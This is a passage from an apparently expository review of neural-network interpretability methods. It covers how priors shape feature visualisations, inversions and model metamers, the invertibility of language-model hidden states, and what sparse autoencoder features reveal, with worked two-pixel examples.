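| Blank starting image, or a penalty on size or smoothness | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Weights that change the first pixel faster, standing in for the deep image prior | (1.6, 0.4) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Average of natural images, from an inverse network trained with squared error | (1.33, 0.67) | 2 | 0.67 |
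| Natural images in their usual proportions, from a perfect sampler | (2, 0) twice as often as (0, 2) | 2 | 2 or −2 |

The unit determines only the sum of the two pixel values. Their difference comes from the prior, if the prior includes the starting image and the optimiser. Someone who saw only (2, 0) might conclude that the unit detects a bright pixel next to a dark one, and could not tell from the picture alone that this is wrong.

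### How the network and the prior share the result

In real networks, how much of the image is left undetermined varies by layer. AlexNet's first layer determines the photograph almost completely, so a prior has little effect there. Its fully connected layers leave about 150,000 independent directions undetermined. In activation maximisation, the candidate images are also not equally good solutions, because the search aims for higher activations.

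Nor does each detail belong entirely to the network or to the prior. In the tilted distribution that EnergyDPS aims for, the relative frequency of two images x and x′ depends on both:

$$\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{q_\beta(x')}=\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x')}+\beta\,\big(s(x)-s(x')\big)$$

If two images produce equal activations, the last term is zero and only the prior determines their relative frequency, so (2, 0) stays twice as common as (0, 2) for every β. If the activations differ, both terms matter. Among natural images, the blank image is 3.5 times as common as (2, 0), but with β = 1 the unit's activation makes (2, 0) about twice as common as the blank image. Much of a realistic picture probably comes from both terms in this way. One part of an object raises the activation, and the prior adds whatever usually surrounds that part.

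A viewer cannot tell the two apart, but a researcher who has the network can, by changing a detail and measuring the activation again. Replacing (2, 0) with (1, 1) leaves the activation at 2, so the unit does not need the second pixel to be dark. Changing one detail in a photograph without disturbing others is hard, so most available tests change the whole network or the whole prior instead.

### The case for weak priors and the case for learned ones

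Ulyanov and colleagues prefer an untrained prior because a learned one may push reconstructions towards its training data. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues accept that learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures, but similarly warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. On this view, a rough picture with one recognisable part can be better evidence of what the network has learned than a photorealistic one.

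*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced DGN-AM, counters that weak priors can also mislead, because people draw conclusions from what a picture lacks. Early class images showed scattered fragments, which encouraged the hypothesis that classifiers often ignore an object's overall structure. DGN-AM produced whole lamps and birds, which suggests that the fragments came from the weak priors instead.

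Both concerns are reasonable, and they apply to different details. An untrained prior can add smoothness, texture or repetition, but not a recognisable object such as a fox. A generator trained on ImageNet can add ears to a fox because the foxes in its training images usually have them.

### Whether an untrained network is neutral

An untrained network still produces some kinds of image more readily than others. In the images that Ulyanov and colleagues generated with random weights, the size of the structures depended on the network's depth. When they used the prior to fill large holes in photographs, it continued the textures from the surrounding area. Because the prior tends to repeat textures, several similar patches in a class image could come from the untrained network, or they could mean that the network under study tolerates repeated parts.

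The best network design depends on the task. Deeper networks filled holes better, but adding skip connections to a ResNet-style design made the results much worse. A design with a few narrow skip connections worked best for removing camera noise. Ulyanov and colleagues suspect that very wide skip connections let the network fit noise too quickly, while having none makes fitting too slow. The step size also changed how the network filled a large hole.

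The two visualisation experiments used different versions of the prior. For inversion, the network enlarged its internal maps by copying the nearest value. For activation maximisation, it interpolated between values, used filters of different sizes and received fresh noise at each step. The designs were compared only on restoration tasks, so the results do not show how much an inversion or a class image would change with another design.

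Researchers also choose these designs because they work well on photographs, so some knowledge of photographs enters the prior even without training.

### Changing the network and keeping the generator

Nguyen and his co-authors tested whether the whole objects in their pictures came from the generator. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's design, each on the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes and 1,000 copies of those classes with altered photographs. For the first network, they cut each photograph in the copies into quarters and shuffled them. For the second, they reordered the colour channels from red, green and blue to blue, red and green. For the third, they blurred the photographs. They then visualised all the class outputs with the same generator, trained only on ordinary photographs.

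Pictures for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail. Those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, the rearranged colours or a washed-out image, depending on the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the pictures closely reflect what the units have learned and that the prior is not the only source of their structure, colour and sharpness.

This is good evidence that the generator does not make every unit's picture look natural, although the researchers judged the pictures by eye. It is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers. A network that has to separate whole robins from cut-up ones must learn how a robin's parts fit together, but ordinary training never requires this. An ordinary robin output could therefore respond the same way however the parts are arranged and still produce a picture of a whole robin, because the generator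 tends to produce whole ones.

The generator from the two-pixel example, which can brighten only one pixel at a time, shows the gap. Starting from a slightly bright first pixel, it gives these results:

| Unit | Image |
|---|---|
| x₂ − x₁ | (0, 2) |
| x₁ − x₂ | (2, 0) |
| x₁ + x₂ | (2, 0) |

Reversing the signs in x₂ − x₁ reverses the picture, so the generator does not alone determine the picture. Yet x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give the same picture, even though only x₁ − x₂ falls when the second pixel brightens. A more decisive experiment would be to train a classifier on whole and cut-up robins under a single label, so that the arrangement of the parts could not help it classify them. If the generator still produced whole robins, the arrangement would be coming from the generator.

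In a second experiment, on pose, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes whose generated pictures had not shown the object in a standard view (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest). They moved the photographs with a standard view into new classes, enlarged the small classes with altered copies, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The pictures generated for the new classes included an entire bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier standing on its feet. Those for the original five classes, which kept the remaining photographs, were still untypical. The pose therefore depends at least partly on what the unit has learned, though this network too had to learn a distinction that ordinary training does not require.

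The researchers attribute the atypical pictures to variety in the training photographs, and their counts mostly support this. But 18% of the cup photographs and 19% of the joystick photographs showed a standard view, yet only the generated joystick pictures often showed one. Something besides the share of standard views must affect the result.

The generator also produced different pictures as the same network trained. Nguyen and colleagues visualised a CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps. The pictures began blurry and became clearer as accuracy rose over the first 200,000 steps. Pictures for "swimming trunks" first showed people against a blue ocean, then gradually changed to show the clothing itself by about 300,000 steps. The generator stayed the same throughout, so this change must have come from the classifier, though some details of the final trunks may still have come from the generator.

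They also trained two networks on 10% and 25% of ImageNet until they labelled all their training photographs correctly. These networks labelled only 20.2% and 31.5% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for a network trained on the full collection. The pictures made from them were recognisable but worse. Within one network, however, the clarity of a picture is a poor guide to how accurately the network recognises that class. The least accurate classes had pictures about as good as the most accurate ones, apparently because the low scores came from confusion between nearly identical classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

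When the generator is fixed, the difference between two pictures is often more informative than either picture alone. The "bullfrog" pictures had darker, rougher skin than the "tree frog" pictures, and the photographs that most activated the two outputs differed in the same way. The synthetic images of Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable from each other, as were the photographs of the two species, so the generator had not introduced a difference.

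The generator gives mixed results with networks trained on other data. It produced convincing pictures for the scene classifier, so it is not limited to the ImageNet classes. The pictures were less sharp for a classifier trained on videos of 101 human activities. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either the altered architecture or the unfamiliar subject could be responsible. ImageNet photographs mostly centre on objects, while the videos show people in action. If the subject is the cause, the blur comes from the limits of the generator's training data and could be mistaken for imprecision in what the classifier has learned.

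### Changing the prior and keeping the network

Tests that change the prior give less reassuring results. When DGN-AM was applied to the same CaffeNet outputs, generators for convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while generators for fully connected layers produced coherent objects, so the prior affects whether a whole object appears. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how recognisable the pictures were and how strongly they activated the units, although one would expect a correlation if whole objects activated the units much more than fragments did.

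This is consistent with the experiment with altered photographs, because a unit can contain information about an object's structure and still respond strongly to pieces of it. A generator that coordinates distant parts then produces a structure that activates the unit, perhaps slightly more than the same pieces would in another arrangement, but the picture alone does not show how large that difference is.

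Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet-trained diffusion model in EnergyDPS with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Over the 100 DINOv3 features, the average QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the average NRQM score hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74). They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the pictures and that people should interpret visualisations relative to the prior that produced them.

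The conclusion is sensible, but these scores measure only how good an image looks, not the distortion. A face model could generate an attractive face for a feature that responds to candles and still score well. A more useful test would be to show people the pictures from both models and check whether their descriptions of each feature agree.

They also varied the steering strength for one feature, which seems to respond to heart shapes. They generated 2,000 images at each setting and measured how far each set was from unsteered images using kernel inception distance (KID), which compares two sets of images through another network's representations.

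| Images | Average activation | KID from unsteered images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, second sample | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak steering | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium steering | 10.28 | 49.47 |
| Strong steering | 16.17 | 64.66 |

The diffusion model almost never activates this feature without steering, so the feature clearly changes what appears in the steered pictures. But KID compares whole collections of pictures, so it cannot identify which parts of a picture the feature controls.

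The test in which Zhou and colleagues added a description of a great white shark is more revealing. If f(x) measures how well an image matches the description and η sets the strength of the text, the target distribution is

$$q(x)\propto\big[p(x)\exp(\eta f(x))\big]\exp(\beta s(x))$$

The expression in square brackets does not depend on the feature, so it acts as a new prior that favours sharks. The experiment therefore changes the prior while keeping the feature and its activation nearly fixed. Across the four pictures shown, the match with the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the subject changed completely. The researchers then replaced the text with a reference image and rewarded pixel-by-pixel similarity to it. The activation again stayed about the same, while the pictures came to resemble the reference.

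These results support the worry about the prior, but they do not show that an ordinary diffusion prior distorts a picture as much as a deliberate request for a shark does. Zhou and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change. If the average of f must be at least r while the average activation stays the same, the KL divergence from the feature's original distribution q_β is at least

$$\sup_{\eta\ge0}\Big(\eta r-\log\mathbb E_{q_\beta}\big[e^{\eta f(x)}\big]\Big)$$

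In the two-pixel example with a large β, the original distribution produces (2, 0) two thirds of the time and (0, 2) one third of the time. If f is 1 for (0, 2) and 0 otherwise, and its average must be 0.9, the bound is 0.70. Drawing (0, 2) 90% of the time reaches this bound exactly. The activation is still 2 for every image, so measuring it would not reveal the change.

### The green regions

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a very weak prior but still had to consider whether a detail came from the prior or the network. When they inverted the fully connected layers of the 16-layer VGG network, some reconstructions had large green areas. They considered these "likely to be intrinsic to the networks" because the prior only encourages smoothness and treats all colour channels equally. They had also replaced an earlier penalty on pixel values that might have slightly biased the colours.

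The argument from equal treatment is strong, within limits. Suppose a two-pixel unit computes x₁ + 2x₂, and the prior is a penalty on x₁² + x₂², which treats the pixels equally. The image with the lowest penalty at activation 2 is (0.4, 0.8). The second pixel is brighter only because the unit gives it more weight. By the same reasoning, a prior that treats red, green and blue equally should not turn an area green unless the network responds more strongly to green there.

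A smoothness prior spreads colour, so it could turn a network's slight bias towards green into a large green area. The hue would come from the network, but the size of the area would depend on both the network and the prior.

The argument also does not explain why the network would favour green. Grass and leaves in the training photographs are an obvious possible cause. One could test this by training the same network on photographs with the green and blue channels swapped and repeating the inversions. If the training photographs are the cause, the large areas should turn blue.

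### Classifiers that need almost no prior

If the network under study can be changed, another option is to train it so that the search needs little help. Mahendran and Vedaldi had suggested in 2016 that sufficiently regular representations might avoid the instability that adversarial noise exploits. This noise consists of small changes to an image, often invisible to people, that change a classifier's answer. Adversarial training makes a classifier resist them. For each training image x with label y, an inner search finds the small change δ that most increases the classifier's loss L, and training then reduces the loss on the changed image:

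$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the classifier's weights and ε limits the size of the change. Despite the similar name, this is unrelated to the adversarial training of image generators, which uses a discriminator.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted adversarially robust classifiers by gradient descent on the pixels, without a smoothness penalty or a generator. The reconstructions resembled the original photographs. With an ordinary classifier, the same search could match the representation while the image still looked like its starting point. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated recognisable images of a class by raising its score. They started from random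 draws from a simple distribution fitted to photographs of the class, so some of the colour and layout came from those photographs.

A variant of the two-pixel example shows why this works. Suppose the only natural images are (0, 0) and (2, 0). The units x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ then agree on every natural image, so they do equally well in ordinary training. A change of length ε to the image can shift x₁ by at most ε but x₁ + 5x₂ by about 5.1ε, so adversarial training favours x₁. If we start from a blank image and search for an activation of 2, we reach the natural image (2, 0) for x₁ and the faint image (0.08, 0.38) for x₁ + 5x₂.

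These experiments show that a classifier can contain enough information to produce recognisable objects without a generator, and that the noise in ordinary pre-images is not simply a defect of gradient ascent. But they do not show that an ordinary classifier contains the same objects hidden under the noise. In the example, the clear picture belongs to a different unit from x₁ + 5x₂. The picture (0.08, 0.38) accurately shows what x₁ + 5x₂ responds to, because that unit is more sensitive to the second pixel.

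Adversarial training also moves part of the prior from the search into the network. Someone must choose which changes to an image are too small to matter, and that choice reflects what people notice in photographs. A picture from an adversarially trained classifier is good evidence about that classifier, but an ordinary classifier may rely on other features, as DEXTER's differing reports on the class "jeep" suggest.

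## What reconstructions show about the differences a network ignores

The prior fills in any detail that a representation leaves undetermined, but the fact that the detail is undetermined is evidence about the network. If two images look different and Φ(x) = Φ(x′), the layer ignores whatever distinguishes them, which is called an invariance. Later layers receive only Φ, so they cannot recover the difference, and invariance cannot decrease with depth. The unit in the two-pixel example gives (2,0) and (0,2) the same activation, so it is invariant to moving brightness between the pixels.

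### Why one reconstruction is not enough

A photograph and one reconstruction of it have roughly the same representation, but they may happen to differ very little. In the two-pixel example, the unit does not determine both pixels, but a single search can make it seem to. A search for an activation of 2 that starts at (1.8, 0) ends at (1.9, 0.1), very close to the natural image (2, 0). Searches from other starting points end elsewhere on the line.

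A failed search can also look like an invariance. With a strong penalty on size, the search for an activation of 2 stopped at (0.33, 0.33), well short of the target. Someone who assumed the search had succeeded and compared that image with (2,0) might conclude that the unit ignores overall brightness. Measuring the representation of every reconstruction reveals this mistake.

Differences between reconstructions that closely match a layer's target activations are good evidence of what the layer ignores. Features the reconstructions share are harder to interpret, because they may come from the prior or the search.

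### Repeated, moved and enlarged parts

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed each of three images four times from several layers of the 16-layer VGG network. The reconstructions of a spoonbill (a wading bird) from a late convolutional layer differed slightly in pose, mainly in the position of the legs. The reconstructions of an abstract painting had the same overall texture but differed in the positions of corners, the number and direction of edges, and the colours of patches.

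The second fully connected layer allowed much larger changes. Its reconstructions of the spoonbill and a monkey contained several copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes. The monkey's eye was also about 20% larger than in the original, and the patches of the painting about 70% larger. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deepest layers treat an image and a scrambled arrangement of its parts as equivalent.

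The evidence is weaker for the fully connected layer, where the prior was strongest and the match to the target was less consistent, judging by the tests on AlexNet. The prior may also contribute to the enlargement, since a picture with larger patches has fewer edges and so a smaller smoothness penalty. But it can't be the only cause, because deep reconstructions from the other networks were less enlarged under the same prior.

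### Samples from faces and photographs

When a decoder returns many natural-looking images for one representation, the differences among them show what the layer ignores in images it might actually receive. Rombach and colleagues applied their invertible network to FaceNet, a face-recognition network that gives similar outputs for photographs of the same person. They drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and much of it was in head pose, which a face-recognition network should ignore. Glasses remained visible in the samples from every layer.

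Because the glasses are a shared feature, they needed a separate test. Rombach and colleagues edited one attribute of a face at a time (hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age or smile) and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. The output was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses, and the researchers suggest that FaceNet may fail to identify people who have put on glasses.

They also compared two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and one on a stylised version in which the photographs have lost their usual textures. When they decoded the ordinary network's representation of a patch of pure texture, the samples showed whole objects of the corresponding class, but when they decoded its representation of a stylised photograph, the object was unrecognisable. The network trained on stylised images preserved the objects in such photographs. The ordinary classifier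 evidently relies heavily on texture, and different training data can reduce that reliance.

Bordes and colleagues used their diffusion decoder, RCDM, to study networks trained without labels. Many of these networks learn to give the same output for altered copies of a photograph, such as crops or greyscale versions. During training, a small network called a projector takes the main network's representation as input, and the training objective applies only to the projector's output. After training, researchers usually discard the projector and use the main network's representation.

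The samples show why discarding the projector works. Samples decoded from the main network varied little and preserved even an animal's pose and size, while those decoded from the projector varied much more. When Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph before encoding it, samples from the main network reflected changes in scale, changes in background colour and conversion to greyscale, but not vertical shifts. The projector seemed to retain scale but lose the background colour and whether the photograph was in colour. Most of the invariance that training encourages therefore arises in the projector. A linear classifier was also about 10 percentage points more accurate on the main network's representation than on the projector's.

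Bordes and colleagues also found that samples for a network trained with labels varied more in background and style, and they infer that the network discards this information. This comparison is less reliable because RCDM matched that network's representations less closely, so decoder error may account for some of the extra variation.

### Model metamers

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to people because the eye has only three kinds of colour receptor. Vision scientists call such stimuli metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. These model metamers are synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen layer.

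Feather and colleagues start the inversion from white noise. They deliberately use no prior, such as a smoothness penalty or a generator, because a prior could make a picture recognisable even if the layer's own invariances are very unlike a person's.

A metamer had to pass two checks. By three measures, it had to match the natural input far better than random pairs of training examples matched each other. The network also had to give both inputs the same label. For networks trained without labels, Feather and colleagues added a simple classifier so that they could apply the second check.

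They then asked people to identify the metamers. If a network ignores only differences that are also irrelevant to human recognition, people should recognise each metamer as the same kind of thing as the original. They don't have to find the two indistinguishable, which would be too strict a test for a network trained on a single task. Participants chose from 16 categories in the vision experiments and from a list of 793 spoken words in the hearing experiments. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

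The first vision experiment covered five standard ImageNet classifiers, and a second covered five networks trained on larger collections. For all ten, people recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell with later layers until it was close to chance. The networks still classified the metamers as reliably as the originals. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result, and their late metamers sounded like noise.

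Poor searches do not explain why the metamers became unrecognisable. The activations usually matched with correlations close to 1, and the small differences in match did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Training with labels does not explain it either, since the metamers of four networks trained without labels also became unrecognisable.

Training on stylised images didn't help either, although it had clearly changed Rombach and colleagues' samples. The two methods examine different parts of the pre-image. The samples cover only natural images, and stylised training changed which of these a layer treats alike. Metamers can be any input, and the layer still treated noise like a natural image.

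A noisy metamer shows that the layer's representation does not exclude the noise. Other images with the same representation can be free of it, as the original photograph is. A search that starts from noise can leave in any noise that doesn't affect the activations, because removing it would not improve the match.

### What makes metamers recognisable

Feather and colleagues tested networks trained with adversarial training, which also makes ordinary inversions look natural without a prior. People recognised these networks' metamers significantly more often than those of standard networks, but less often than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties to the search for a standard AlexNet's metamers also made them easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training.

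Metamers reveal the opposite fault to adversarial noise, because people notice how they differ from the original but the network responds to both in nearly the same way. Fixing one fault does not necessarily fix the other. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to adversarial noise was not significantly correlated with how well people recognised the metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099).

Two modified AlexNets also show that resistance to adversarial noise does not by itself determine how recognisable a network's metamers are. One blurs its internal maps before reducing their size, so that fine patterns do not turn into false coarse ones. The other starts with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and was trained with noise added to their output. The two networks resisted adversarial noise equally well, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often.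 This difference was largest at intermediate layers.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the others. Other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Most of the unrecognisable metamers therefore seem to reflect quirks of a single network rather than something that object recognition requires. Adversarial training appears to remove some of these quirks.

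People may have quirks of this kind too, but nobody can yet generate human metamers to find out. Passing the test also proves little, since a network that copied its input unchanged would have no metamer except the original and so would pass perfectly.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, then matches one image to several networks at once by switching between them every few steps. With suitable settings, the shared images were natural-looking and recognisable. These results are consistent with the idea of quirks, but the shared images are recognisable partly because each network adds constraints. If a second unit computes 2x₁ + x₂, for example, only (2,0) matches the activations that (2,0) produces in both units. A recognisable shared metamer therefore shows what the networks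 retain collectively, not what any one of them retains.

The search method also affects which ignored differences are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares metamers with images found by a gradient-free search. For late layers of standard networks, the gradient-free images were much further from the original photograph than the metamers, yet other networks classified them far more accurately. So metamers are only one sample of what a layer ignores, and not necessarily typical. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the metamer approach to networks that process graphs, and *MAME* extends it to searches guided by human feedback.

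### Information that is present, used or represented as a concept

A successful reconstruction shows that a layer contains information about some detail. It does not show that later layers use the detail or that the network has a concept of it, though people easily read it that way.

Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the network's output is simply h₁. A decoder can recover both pixels exactly:

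$$x_1=\tfrac12(h_1+h_2),\qquad x_2=\tfrac12(h_1-h_2)$$

The layer contains the difference between the pixels, but the output doesn't depend on it. The decoder weights h₂ as heavily as h₁, even though the network gives h₂ no weight. A perfect reconstruction would therefore look the same whether or not the network used h₂.

The layer also contains enough information to work out whether exactly one pixel is bright, but no unit computes this. Working it out takes a further calculation, which a large decoder can learn but the network itself may never perform. A claim that the network has a concept of "one bright pixel" would need evidence that something inside it responds to that property across many different images.

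Real networks also carry information that they do not pass on. In Bordes and colleagues' experiments, the main network retained whether a photograph was in colour, but the projector directly above it seemed to discard that information. Showing that a network uses a detail requires an intervention, such as changing the detail and measuring the output. Editing the faces did this for FaceNet, whereas the samples alone had shown only that information about glasses was available.

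A reconstruction can show that a network does not use a detail, but not that it does use one. If a layer is invariant to a detail, no later layer can use that detail unless a connection bypasses the layer. For this reason, Feather and colleagues chose only layers where all branches of a network meet.

### Language models, where inversion can return the exact input

The gap between the information a network's internal state contains and the information the network uses is widest in language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a language model's internal state almost surely determines its input text. A function is injective if no two inputs give the same output. The result covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, which process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and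 predict the next one. The internal state here is the final layer's representation at the last token, r(s; θ), for a prompt s and weights θ.

For any two different prompts, the proof considers the squared distance between their representations as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

If a transformer's components are suitably smooth, h is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of making the prompts collide. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, the probability that any pair of them collides is also zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that this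 probability remains zero after a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps.

In the two-pixel example, a unit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ gives the three natural images activations of 0, 2w₁ and 2w₂. These differ unless the weights are equal or one of them is zero, which almost never happens with random weights. The unit x₁ + x₂ is an exception. But if the weights are 1 and 1.0001, the two nonzero activations are 2 and 2.0002, which differ too little to matter for most purposes. And if the pixels can take any value, a whole line of images still shares each activation. Injectivity on a finite list of inputs is a much weaker property than injectivity on all possible inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

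They compared every pair of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in real models and found no collisions. They also recovered prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the hidden state at every position. Each state depends only on the current token and those before it, so the algorithm can find the first token by trying candidates until the state matches, then move on to the second. It uses a gradient to choose which candidates to try first. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

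When a search fails to recover part of an input, the failure can be mistaken for an invariance. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjust a continuous vector for each position and only then choose a real token near it. With their standard settings, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts from GPT-2 exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens, the share rose to 97.5%, so the hidden states had kept information that the first search missed. Most of the first search's mistakes were in common function words, and without the second search one might have concluded that GPT-2 discards them. Feeding the recovered tokens back into the model would also have exposed the errors, because by the end of a prompt the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones.

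The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The most similar pairs of prompts also became harder to separate as prompts grew longer. The distance between two states may be a better guide to what a model nearly ignores than whether the states differ at all.

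Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the cause when an attempt to read something from a hidden state fails. This follows from their result, within the limits of numerical precision, but the result also means that exact inversion returns the prompt and reveals no invariance. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to next-token probabilities, so even the output would almost surely identify the whole prompt, including words that barely affect the prediction. The theorem also holds for random weights before training, so the hidden states of an untrained model determine the text as fully as a trained model's do, although the untrained model has learned nothing about language.

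## Whether a unit's preferred image shows a concept

The claim that a unit detects dogs has four parts. People tend to make this claim when activation maximisation produces a picture of a dog, but one iconic image supports some of the parts much better than others.

| What the claim requires | What would support it | What one iconic image adds |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to dogs | High activations on photographs of many breeds, poses and settings | One dog-like input activates it strongly |
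| It responds to little else | Low activations on a wide range of other photographs | Nothing |
| This holds across its range of activation | Dogs at moderate activations as well as the highest | Evidence about the top of the range only |
| The network uses it to detect dogs | Worse performance on dogs when someone suppresses the unit | Nothing, unless the unit is the class output for dogs |

Even the evidence in the first row assumes that the prior did not turn a patch of fur into a dog. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) quote a warning by Leavitt and Morcos that such pictures also encourage viewers to assume that the picture represents everything the unit does, and that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task.

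### Pictures that reveal an unexpected association

An iconic image can be very useful when it shows something besides the requested concept. In Google's 2015 "Inceptionism" work, the images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Their prior mainly kept neighbouring pixels similar, so the arms could not have come from it.

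The picture does not show how much the arms affect the dumbbell class score. One could count how often arms appear in the training photographs, then compare the score on dumbbells on the floor, dumbbells in someone's hand, and arms without dumbbells. If an arm alone raises the score, the output responds to more than dumbbells.

In 2024, Kazemi and colleagues looked for associations in CLIP by searching for images whose representations match that of a text prompt. The images fitted the prompts, but some also showed gender biases, and even the innocent prompt "a beautiful landscape" could lead to sexual content. CLIP can score any photograph against any text, so such associations are easy to check without synthetic images. To test a suspected link between a profession and men, one would compare the scores of photographs of men and women doing the same job.

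In both cases the picture suggested a hypothesis that researchers can test on real photographs. Each picture had to show only one thing that activates the output but should not, rather than everything that activates it.

### Units that respond to several kinds of image

Images that activate a unit can look very different and still belong to one concept. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's 2016 paper *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* describes a class output for grocery stores, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront. A single search for a preferred image may show one of these facets or mix them into an image that resembles neither. The researchers therefore grouped training photographs by similarity, averaged some from each group and started a separate search from each average. This gives a picture for each facet, but it can't find a facet missing from the photographs.

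Other units respond to things with no apparent connection, like the GoogLeNet unit for cats, foxes and cars. If cat features are slightly easier to strengthen than car features during the search, every picture may show a cat. The pictures correctly show something the unit responds to, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the unit detects only cats.

Comparing methods can help to identify such units. Zhou and colleagues show a DINOv3 neuron whose four most activating photographs have different subjects. MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS also produced very different pictures for it, often little more than texture. Different priors can cause some of the differences between the methods' images, but the photographs, which involve no generator, also differ in subject.

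A concept may also have no unit of its own. Suppose a layer has two units, and a dog activates them as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a boat as (0.7, 0.7). The search returns a dog for the first unit and a car for the second. Neither picture shows a boat, although the layer's activations distinguish boats from dogs and cars. Kriegeskorte, in a 2015 passage quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, suggested that the meaningful signals could lie in combinations of units, and that units with an obvious meaning may be the exception.

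### How far sparse autoencoder features help

A sparse autoencoder could give the boat a feature of its own:

$$f=\max(0,\;0.7h_1+0.7h_2-0.7)$$

This feature has an activation of 0.28 for a boat and 0 for a dog or a car alone. But if activations add when two objects appear together, a dog next to a car gives (1, 1) and a feature activation of 0.7. Activation maximisation may then produce a dog in a car, even if the feature responds almost only to boats in the training photographs. So a cleaner unit's preferred image may still not be typical of what the unit responds to.

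When Zhou and colleagues compared 100 features with 100 neurons, GPT-5.4 gave 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons a clarity score of 3 or 4 out of 4. About a quarter of the features still had no clear shared concept. The features' average score matches that in the main experiment, which used only features with high activations. If these are the same features, the comparison may overstate their advantage over randomly chosen neurons. The ratings also measure only whether four pictures have something in common, so they provide little evidence of what else activates the feature.

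In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) tested whether a ResNet-18 classifier uses its features. The classifier sorted images from Imagenette, a set of ten very different ImageNet classes, and Flovik applied an autoencoder to the layer just before the class scores. For one feature, activation maximisation turned noise into round shapes and then into objects with the texture of a golf ball.

To suppress a feature, Flovik reduced the classifier's final weights:

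$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}\,\max(0,\;1-\alpha|c_j|)$$

Here w_ij connects entry j of the layer to class i, c_j is the size of that entry in the feature's direction, and α sets the strength of the suppression. Suppressing the feature most associated with churches reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. This is much better evidence that the network uses the feature than any picture would be. The edit also weakens other features that share the same entries, so it isn't perfectly specific.

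Another feature responds to tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, and strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the network can recognise churches by other features, such as steeples and stained glass, but depends on the tower feature to recognise some older, column-shaped pumps. Most people shown a picture of a tower would probably have guessed that the feature mattered more for churches.

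More features were shared between classes on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The smaller classifier's features may match concepts closely partly because it has so few classes to separate.

### The most activating image and a typical one

Even when a feature has a clear meaning, the images generated for it can differ with activation. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one DINOv3 feature at a range of activations. Those at lower activations showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball, while those at higher activations consistently showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. An iconic image of this feature would show the ball and leave out the court.

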